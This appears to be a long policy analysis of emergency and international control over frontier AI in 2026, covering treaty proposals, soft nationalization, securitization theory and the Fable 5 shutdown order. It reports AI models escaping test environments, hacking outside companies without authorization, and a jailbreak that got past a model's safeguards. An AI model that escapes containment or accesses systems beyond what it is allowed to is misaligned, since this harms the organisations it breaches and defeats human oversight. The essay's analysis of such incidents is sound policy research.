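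China is the hardest test of whether these proposals are feasible. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, its government cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the US has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Yet the draft would require members to report the code and data behind large training runs and to admit foreign inspectors. In October 2026, MIRI updated a collection of Chinese statements since 2017 expressing willingness to engage on AI governance. These are evidence that China would negotiate, but they don't show that it would let American inspectors into its laboratories. When a version of the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still said the political will for it did not exist.

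MIRI argues that a coalition could enforce a halt without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. That makes the plan more practical, but it also means a few countries would impose the halt on the others.

### How a crisis might produce an agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, hope that a crisis would make international agreement possible. They do not propose a monopoly, and they deliberately avoid choosing between rival ideas of good AI governance.

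Their precedents for such an agreement include the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board, set stricter international standards for banks, and made the G20 the main forum for managing the world economy. Chatham House says this response succeeded because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, people understood its causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly.

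Other crises led to less international change. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted hospitals across England. Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no international institution was responsible for responding. COVID-19 killed millions of people and still led to hardly any lasting international institutions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another.

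An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19. If a model from one country damaged another, the damaged country would have someone to blame, and the two might disagree about whether the cause was an accident, an attack or poor security. A failure that damaged American and Chinese banks equally would be a more promising start for an agreement than one that hurt only one country. The four conditions also help to explain why countries failed to agree on international control of the bomb in 1946, when only one country had it and no established institution could have overseen it.

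Chatham House recommends drafting treaties before a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to reduce the use of certain powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments were willing to sign. For AI, governments would settle a treaty's basic obligations in advance and draft the rest as separate parts, then choose the parts that suited the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines" that would trigger particular responses if crossed. At home, they would prepare emergency powers with preset triggers, judicial limits and public scrutiny.

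This advice is sensible for anyone who wants a monopoly or a looser agreement. Negotiators in a hurry are likely to start from whatever text is ready, so whoever drafted it has a lot of influence over who gets a vote. Poorer countries, for example, had little say in the new banking rules that followed the financial crisis, even though the crisis had hurt them. Chatham House warns that their exclusion entrenched inequalities that continue today.

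The precedents are better evidence that a crisis can produce rules than that it can produce a monopoly. After Chernobyl, countries promised to report nuclear accidents and help one another, but they kept control of their own reactors. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments did not hand banking to a single international bank either. The Baruch Plan is the only one of these cases in which countries considered handing a whole field of technology to an international body, and it failed.

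### The objection that nobody could check a monopoly

Even a monopoly that governments could agree on might be a mistake. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered the question on a smaller scale, comparing one merged Western project with several competing ones. They concluded that merging the projects would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

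Rival developers limit one another's power. Customers can switch, unhappy employees can leave for a competitor, and a government can ask one company whether another's claims are plausible. A single project would remove these checks. It would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be, so people inside the project and their political superiors could gain a great deal of power together.

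Hadshar and Davidson were less sure about the benefits. A merged project would end the race between Western companies, but it might intensify the international race by convincing China that the US was seeking a decisive advantage. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a government could concentrate its best defenses on one project, but that project would become the most attractive target for spies.

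The comparison applies only partly to a worldwide monopoly. The strongest argument for including China is that it would prevent a race between a Western project and a Chinese one. But an international monopoly would also remove foreign competitors, the only developers left that could expose or outperform the controller.

AI can be slowed down without putting it in fewer hands. The group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, published a plan in July 2026 that would slow AI research and require more transparency from companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would also spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants the extra time for society to prepare. The group shares many of MIRI's fears, so its plan is some evidence that a person can take the risk of catastrophe very seriously without wanting a monopoly.

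### Three ways to limit a monopoly

One reply to the objection is that several governments could share control. Forethought's Will MacAskill and Hadshar explored this in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US and its allies created Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member, a company named Comsat, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. Other countries accepted this partly because the terms were provisional. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, the US lost its majority, and Comsat later gave up its management role.

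Intelsat is an attractive precedent for a crisis because governments could sign an unequal agreement quickly and improve it later. The US might accept an AI project on this model more readily than one that gave it no special position, and its allies would have more influence than over a purely American project. But Intelsat's other members kept a lot of leverage because they controlled the telephone networks and ground stations that the satellites needed, and Comsat could not use a satellite to replace their workers or defeat their armies. A country that controlled a very advanced AI project might no longer need its partners by the time the agreement came up for renegotiation.

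Another version of shared control would let governments stop the project themselves. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that would control computing power and models, while countries kept their own means of halting dangerous work, from collective off-switches to intervention by one country in extreme cases. The aim is to prevent tyranny by the international body or anyone else. This would be a stronger check than a vote, because an outvoted country could still act. But a government could use its switch as a threat in an unrelated dispute, and the project might become too unreliable to depend on.

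Another possible safeguard is a narrow mandate. The monopoly could have authority over only the largest training runs, leaving ordinary AI products to private companies. All the proposals since 2023 include something like this. But as training became more efficient, both MAGIC and MIRI's technical body would have reason to lower their limits and bring smaller developers under their control. The mandate would eventually have to widen to keep working. MIRI's restrictions on research are an attempt to avoid having to choose between a wider mandate and an ineffective one.

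Hausenloy and colleagues would share MAGIC's discoveries among its members, and they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to a single site. Sharing discoveries would make the monopoly fairer, but people who receive a medicine from MAGIC gain no power over it. Separate laboratories in different countries would be a better check, as the Acheson-Lilienthal panel recognized about nuclear plants, provided that each had its own copy of the models and enough chips to run them. However, more sites would also create more opportunities for theft.

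A ban avoids part of the problem, because the controllers would have no superintelligence to rule with. Existing models and their inspectors' access to every large computing facility in the member countries would still give them a lot of power, but much less than a successful MAGIC would have. However, MIRI intends its halt to end once superintelligence is safe to build, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending it. Governments would then have to decide whether to allow one project or several.

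## The case that control would stay divided or be given back

Others expect a crisis to change less than Leicht or the supporters of central control predict. They think officials would gain some influence over frontier models, but companies, courts and foreign governments would keep enough power to stop any one authority from taking over. Some doubt that an AI incident would lead to much government action.

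### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control over private AI companies through regulation, contracts and pressure, without ownership. Replying to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single government AI project, they argued that the US government could meet its security aims by combining partial measures, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

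Control might stay divided or be given back because American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would not want to lose that lead. A takeover would also be expensive, and owners would fight it, because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth more than a trillion dollars each and build AI into the rest of their business. Officials also want only some kinds of control. They may care a lot about keeping a model away from foreign spies but very little about the price of a shopping assistant.

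Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen groups of measures, which they call levers. The main ones are:

| Lever | What the government could do | What would stay in private hands |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Require reports, test models, station inspectors at a company | Nearly all decisions, though officials would see them coming |
| Licensing | Approve or refuse large training runs, releases and uses | The choice of what to propose, and the profits |
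| Customer rules | Vet customers, exclude some, or become the only distributor | Research, and usually sales |
| Control of compute | Limit or ration computing power | Priorities within the ration |
| Secrecy and staffing | Require security clearances, classify research, restrict travel | Ownership, but not a free choice of whom to hire or what to publish |
| Contracts | Pay for military or intelligence work | The right to refuse, at least formally |
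| Board seats and shares | Appoint directors, buy a stake, or hold a "golden share" with a veto | Daily management and the other shareholders' profits |

In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, the US learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The US responds with military partnerships, security clearances, government seats on AI company boards and permits for advanced chips, but the companies stay private. In their most extreme scenario, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. The government buys the startup and bans similar private research, but still doesn't take over the leading AI companies.

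The US was already using several of these levers by mid-2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that government control will grow in stages, from reporting and testing, to conditions on training and release, to classified work and priority access to hardware. It says outright seizure would become a serious option only if those stages failed, or after a crisis. Soft nationalization may therefore be a good forecast for ordinary politics but a worse one for the weeks after a disaster.

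### Takeovers that ended

Even an outright takeover can be temporary. The US government took over the railroads in December 1917, during the First World War. In 1918 Congress set a deadline for returning them to their owners, and the government did so in March 1920. In 2009 the government took a 61% stake in General Motors to save it from collapse, and sold its last shares in 2013. The order that took two frontier models offline in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

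Other takeovers have lasted much longer. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis and still had it seventeen years later. The railroads' owners also got back less than they had lost, because the law that returned their property gave federal regulators more power over rates and mergers. Officials had little wish to run a railroad or a car company forever, but they might find frontier AI more useful to keep.

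### Staff, money and customers

Several forces might prevent a lasting takeover, but some depend on normal politics. A useful way to test them is to imagine an AI-enabled attack that kills several thousand people.

A government that seized an AI company would still need its researchers, who could quit. But after so many deaths, some would feel a duty to stay, and officials could restrict the movements of others. AI may also reduce the need for willing researchers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, testified that the leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

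Dependence on private investors is an even weaker limit, because the government could pay instead. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) treat a loss of private funding as a reason for public ownership. A smaller public investment could have a similar effect. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a government stake would lead investors to expect plenty of government contracts. A company that relied on those contracts would find it hard to refuse the government, its main customer.

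Customers have more influence over shutdowns. Businesses and allied governments would suffer if the models they rely on disappeared, so officials would have a strong reason to restore service. After 9/11 the US closed its airspace to civilian flights, but began letting airlines fly again two days later. It grounded one type of aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people, but airlines could still fly other planes. Similarly, the public might accept a long ban on one AI model after a disaster, but not a long ban on AI that the whole economy needed.

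This limits how long officials can keep AI switched off, but not how much they control it while it runs. Customers might not care who approves the next release as long as the service works.

### Courts, Congress and rival agencies

Courts have sometimes blocked a government seizure during a war. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that could have interrupted weapons production for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to seize them. But in 1944, three years after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Court had upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Judges may be less willing to overrule a president who says that lives are at risk than one who is trying to prevent a strike.

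The steel companies also won partly because Congress had not authorized the seizure. After a massacre, Congress might grant whatever authority the president lacked. Three days after 9/11 it authorized military force against those responsible, and only one member voted no. Congress is therefore a better check on a president who exaggerates a minor incident than on one who responds to a real disaster.

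Agencies also compete for control of AI. According to the Cairo Review, cloud companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies and the White House jointly improvised the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A severe crisis would probably reduce this rivalry without ending it. After 9/11, Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but the FBI and CIA stayed separate. Even strong rivalry gives outsiders limited protection, because the president can overrule most agencies.

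### Foreign developers and open-weight models

An AI crisis that killed Americans would not give Washington authority over Chinese AI companies. Beijing already steers those companies through licensing, procurement and access to chips, so The Cairo Review argues that it has little need to seize them. Even if both governments took more control, at least two authorities would still control frontier AI. This division would not protect Americans from their own government, however. The Cairo Review argues that fear of a Chinese breakthrough is one of the triggers that could push Washington toward more control.

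Open-weight models limit control more directly. They trail the best closed models by only a few months. Epoch AI put the average gap in general capabilities at four months for early 2026, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI also found open models much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

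The size of the gap depends on the skill. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. In a joint assessment, British and American government testers then found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

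This force would persist after a crisis that killed thousands, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or add safeguards. The attack might have used an open model, in which case there would be no company to order offline. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. Each attack cost about $1,000.

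A government could still make open models harder to use by forbidding cloud companies from hosting them and stopping American developers from releasing more. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can help, but only at the right chokepoints. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open models and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which takes years and billions of dollars to remove, even though equipment is much harder to hide than copies of a file.

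Politics also protects open models at present. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials were considering a rule that would only make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to avoid angering industry or Beijing. A software trade group has urged Congress to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Officials would probably abandon this caution if investigators traced a mass killing to an open model.

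Open models would still make it very hard to take existing AI away from the public, because people who have downloaded a model can keep and modify it. But they would not guarantee that the public could keep up with a government that has the newest models and far more chips. If AI progress speeds up, a six-month gap will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their models' weights.

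### Incidents that lead to little action

Officials have ignored so many warnings that some people doubt a crisis would concentrate control over AI. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several. After hackers relied on Anthropic's coding agent in a 2025 operation, Congress only held a hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, but did so deep inside a 244-page document. Policymakers also reacted little when hackers attacked nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.

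The breach of Hugging Face in July got much more attention, and the essay suggests that this was partly because OpenAI itself stressed how serious it was. Within two days, House members unveiled a kill-switch bill (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senators from both parties later demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

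Klonick (2026) played down the breach in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, arguing that its real lesson was how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. At the Senate hearing in September, Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", but the senators disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the US did. Ruben Gallego replied that a government that restricts the internet as severely as China's was unlikely to let rogue AI agents operate unchecked. Liu also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify.

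Even an actual disaster might not settle the argument. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects any clear AI disaster to come from a system much weaker than superintelligence. People could then blame that system and keep building stronger ones.

These examples are good evidence that Congress is slow, but weaker evidence about the president, who can act without a new law. The administration restricted Fable 5 in June because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, a much smaller matter than the theft of Mexico's records. How strongly the government reacts seems to depend less on the harm done than on which officials hear about the incident and what powers they have.

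A government could not ignore thousands of deaths, but it might not blame AI for them. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and investigators might never learn that the maker of a new virus had help from an AI model. If AI's role were obvious, officials' past indifference to near misses would be a poor predictor of their response.

### Full control without a takeover

Partial controls could also add up to full control. Suppose that after a crisis an AI company needs official approval for every large training run and every release. Its researchers need security clearances, the government rations its chips, and a director appointed by the president can veto major decisions. The government has not seized the company, and shareholders still own it and collect its profits, but it can do nothing important against the government's wishes.

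Cheng and Katzke expected the boundary between regulation and nationalization to blur, so their prediction that the government will avoid full ownership is only weak evidence that power will stay divided. The Cairo Review argues that the important question is now who decides when a frontier model is safe to release, rather than who owns it. It predicts that AI companies will end up rather like defense contractors, which are privately owned but depend heavily on the state.

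Gradual control would also provoke less resistance than a sudden takeover. Investors would keep their profits, customers would keep their service, and no single event would prompt most employees to quit in protest. A company could challenge a formal order in court more easily than a phone call suggesting that it delay a release.

Partial powers over AI keep control divided if different people hold them and a company can refuse a demand without being ruined. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it stayed in business despite the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk. A company that refused a similar demand after an AI crisis had killed thousands of people would have far fewer defenders.

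## How an AI incident comes to be treated as a security emergency

The US government has largely ignored some AI incidents and reacted strongly to others that did less harm. International relations scholars have a theory of why some dangers get an emergency response, and the second half of 2026 is a good test of it. During those months, AI models broke into outside companies' systems, the people who build such models asked for restraint, and the president called the danger a hoax.

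### A claim and an audience

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a danger becomes a security issue only when people treat it as one. They called this process securitization, and it succeeds when people accept the issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

First, a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a president or a general, says that something valuable will not survive unless the government acts. The thing in danger, which Buzan and colleagues call the referent object, could be a country, a religion or an economy. The speaker asks for measures that the usual rules would forbid or delay, such as secrecy, conscription or seizing property. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim.

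Buzan and colleagues call the claim by itself a securitizing move. It becomes a successful securitization once enough of the audience accepts it for the government to be able to justify emergency measures, even if the government never uses them. Buzan and colleagues thought a move was more likely to succeed if the speaker had authority and the danger resembled things people already feared, such as tanks.

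People can accept a false claim. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The Council never passed the resolution authorizing war that the US and Britain wanted. But Congress had already accepted essentially the same claim and voted to authorize force, and Britain's House of Commons did the same in March. The invasion went ahead, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

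The theory is vague about which audience matters. Paul Roe, a political scientist who studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq, distinguished between the public's moral support, which a government wants, and Parliament's formal support, which it needs. An American president who wants to stop an AI model may need neither, because existing export rules and emergency laws already give the president a lot of power, so the audience that matters could be a dozen officials.

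### Security through routine

Didier Bigo, a French scholar of policing and borders, and others in what became the Paris School think this account relies too much on speeches. Bigo argued that migration became a security issue in Europe largely through the everyday work of police, border and intelligence agencies, which built databases, drew up risk profiles and shared procedures. Their tools and training influenced what they regarded as a threat, and no leader had to declare an emergency. Leicht describes a similar process, in which AI restrictions accumulate agency by agency.

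The two accounts overlap, because Buzan and colleagues accepted that some dangers no longer need dramatic speeches. They gave the example of Dutch dikes, which everyone in the Netherlands already considers urgent. But on their account, speeches and votes should generally show whether AI is becoming an emergency. If Bigo is right, the better evidence is in license applications, testing agreements and secret thresholds, which can multiply while the president says there is nothing to fear.

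Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, combined the two approaches to study official AI policy documents from the US, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which terms often appeared within 15 words of each other. In the American documents, "risk" was the best-connected term, linked to about 39% of the others, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese documents, the word for safety and security was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each government responded to alarm about AI with the kind of administration it already practiced, which in the US meant managing risks sector by sector.

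This only partly supports Bigo, because published documents show how officials write about AI but not what intelligence agencies do with it. The American documents also include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

### Abstract threats and familiar products

Some kinds of AI might be easier to portray as a security emergency than others. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) starts from a psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely. Engineers and customers who use a commercial model every day know its limits, so they should be harder to convince that it threatens civilization. Hardly anyone has used a rival country's secret military AI, so few people could contradict a frightening description of it from experience.

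Max gives three conditions that would help officials turn a commercial technology into a security matter. The first is that AI becomes capable enough to give a country a decisive military advantage, which would make warnings about it more believable. The second is that security agencies control information, because classifying a model keeps most people from learning what it is really like. The third is rivalry with another country, and Max cites the October 2022 US restrictions on chip exports to China as an example. Companies and researchers can resist this by publishing their work and cooperating across borders.

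The paper is theoretical, and Max asks others to test its predictions. It implies that people who work with frontier models would be among the hardest to alarm about them.

### The break-ins

OpenAI was the first to raise the alarm about its own product when it disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face. It also took the most direct measure, pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

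Members of Congress from both parties accepted that the danger was serious. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the kill-switch bill. Senator Mark Warner said the incident showed why the government needed to take part in testing. But Calcalist's *OpenAI incident fuels calls for a government ‘kill switch’ for AI models* points out that Warner had already proposed that the NSA test the most powerful models before release. The break-in gave him a new argument for that plan. The White House reacted more quietly. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed, and an official said he was monitoring the situation.

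Anthropic then reviewed its security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. A vendor had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's official website, called the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "warning shots". It also reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies had asked the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

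CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By then such news was becoming familiar. Similar incidents can strengthen the case that there is a general problem, but they can also lead people to conclude that they can live with it.

The bills before Congress mostly proposed ordinary regulation. One of Moran's bills would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst of them. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk-management plans and audits. The kill-switch bill came closest to creating an emergency power. None of these bills had become law by early December.

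The main new federal measure in the weeks after the break-in was the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models. An executive order in June had already set an August 1 deadline for the framework, so the break-in did not cause it.

### The AI companies ask for restraint

In early September the warnings became more extreme. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that slowing down would be worth it.

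These were almost pure securitizing moves. Experts warned that humanity or the internet was in danger, and they addressed mainly governments because the companies said they could not safely slow the race by themselves. But the speakers also sold the technology. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator critical of AI companies, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Even a sympathetic audience has reason to doubt a company that publicly asks for regulation while privately lobbying against it.

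Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the US could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". This was also a security argument, about a threat to American leadership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) had warned a year earlier that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a nearly irresistible case against regulating it. Max expected rivalry with China to make people more willing to accept emergency controls on AI, but Bessent used it as a reason to refuse them.

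### The "hoax" and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 14 Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him mocking the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" and reports that he compared it to warnings about climate change. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

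Some influential people already agreed with him. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, thought people were exaggerating the risks. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested it was a coordinated campaign tied to the election season.

Buzan and colleagues generally hoped for desecuritization, their term for returning an issue to normal politics. Trump's posts did only part of that. He rejected the companies' claim of danger, but he also described a conspiracy against AI that he said pleased only China, and he claimed the authority to deal with the danger himself. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his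 administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things.

Two weeks later Trump invited AI executives to the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord that would let the industry largely police itself. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, would lead the task force, which would report to Trump and his chief of staff. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the FTC chairman as a joint leader.

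Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Bigo's account, because intelligence officials are likely to see AI as an intelligence problem. But the announcement described the force as a group that would coordinate federal policy, keep America ahead, and consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. It did not declare an emergency or mention any power to stop a model. Trump had not accepted that there was a crisis, but he had created an office that could manage one. The force might matter more later, since a president who decided to act would already have a small group of officials who answered directly to the White House.

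### Guardrails in November

Trump's tone softened after the midterm elections on November 3, in which Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). In an interview that CBS broadcast five days later, he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he was open to working on them with Democrats but left unclear how strict they would be. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the Republican losses, because voters had many other reasons to punish his party, including a war with Iran.

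On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, and then said the US opposed regulation that would control and stifle it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, uses the same word, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead. If Trump opposed only "globalist" regulation, he would be rejecting an international authority and could still want strict controls at home. Prokerala's article found no new order, bill or rule in the remarks.

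That month the Commerce Department moved to extend its licensing of advanced AI chips to data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep China from using American chips in other countries. The new rule had nothing to do with the break-ins. An alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia had just strengthened the position of members of Congress who wanted stricter controls. Business Standard notes the contrast between the new restrictions and Trump's speech against regulation.

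### How the theories did

Between July and November, many people claimed that AI was a threat to survival. Some members of Congress and many AI researchers accepted the claim, but the president did not, and no new emergency power followed. This roughly fits the theory of Buzan and colleagues. The June order that took two models offline fits less well, because officials acted without first persuading Congress or the public that AI threatened the country's survival. The theory can explain the order only if the audience was a few people inside the government, in which case outsiders could learn that a securitization had succeeded only after it was over.

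Bigo's approach explains more of what the government did. Officials finished the review framework on time and extended the chip licensing while Trump was dismissing or playing down the danger. The approach also helps explain what officials did in June, when they used an existing export rule for an unusual purpose. But it is hard to disprove, because agencies are always adopting some new procedure, and it gives little reason to expect reversals such as Trump's cancellation of Biden's order. The voluntary accord also fits the approach poorly, since it left much of the policing to the companies themselves.

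Max's prediction about familiar products did badly, because the people with the most direct experience of frontier models were among the most frightened, while the president, who has much less, was dismissive. Max could reply that Hubinger and Amodei mainly feared future systems that nobody has used. But the most abstract version of the threat, robots taking over the world, was the easiest for Trump to ridicule. Officials took stronger action over narrower problems that an agency could write a rule about, such as a way around one model's safeguards or the shipment of chips to particular countries.

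## The 2026 order that took two frontier models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order is the closest thing so far to a real test of emergency control over AI. It lasted only 18 days, but when it ended, OpenAI was waiting for government approval to release a model of its own.

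### From Mythos to the shutdown

In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to a new model, Mythos. It warned that a wider release would be too risky because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. By early June, about 200 firms could use it through Project Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

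The warning prompted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump backed out a few hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, then signed a weaker version on June 2. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Participating developers would let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. Under one clause, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

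A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Fable 5 passes certain questions about hacking and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations.

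The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether in the United States or abroad, and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not comply at short notice without cutting off everyone, so it suspended both models for all users.

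On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, mainly US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

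Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited preview.

### Two accounts of the vulnerability

The government feared that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account of events with the administration's, which David Sacks gave. According to Sacks, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak. That company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when officials asked. In his account, the government then imposed export controls reluctantly,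 as a last resort.

Anthropic described a much smaller danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

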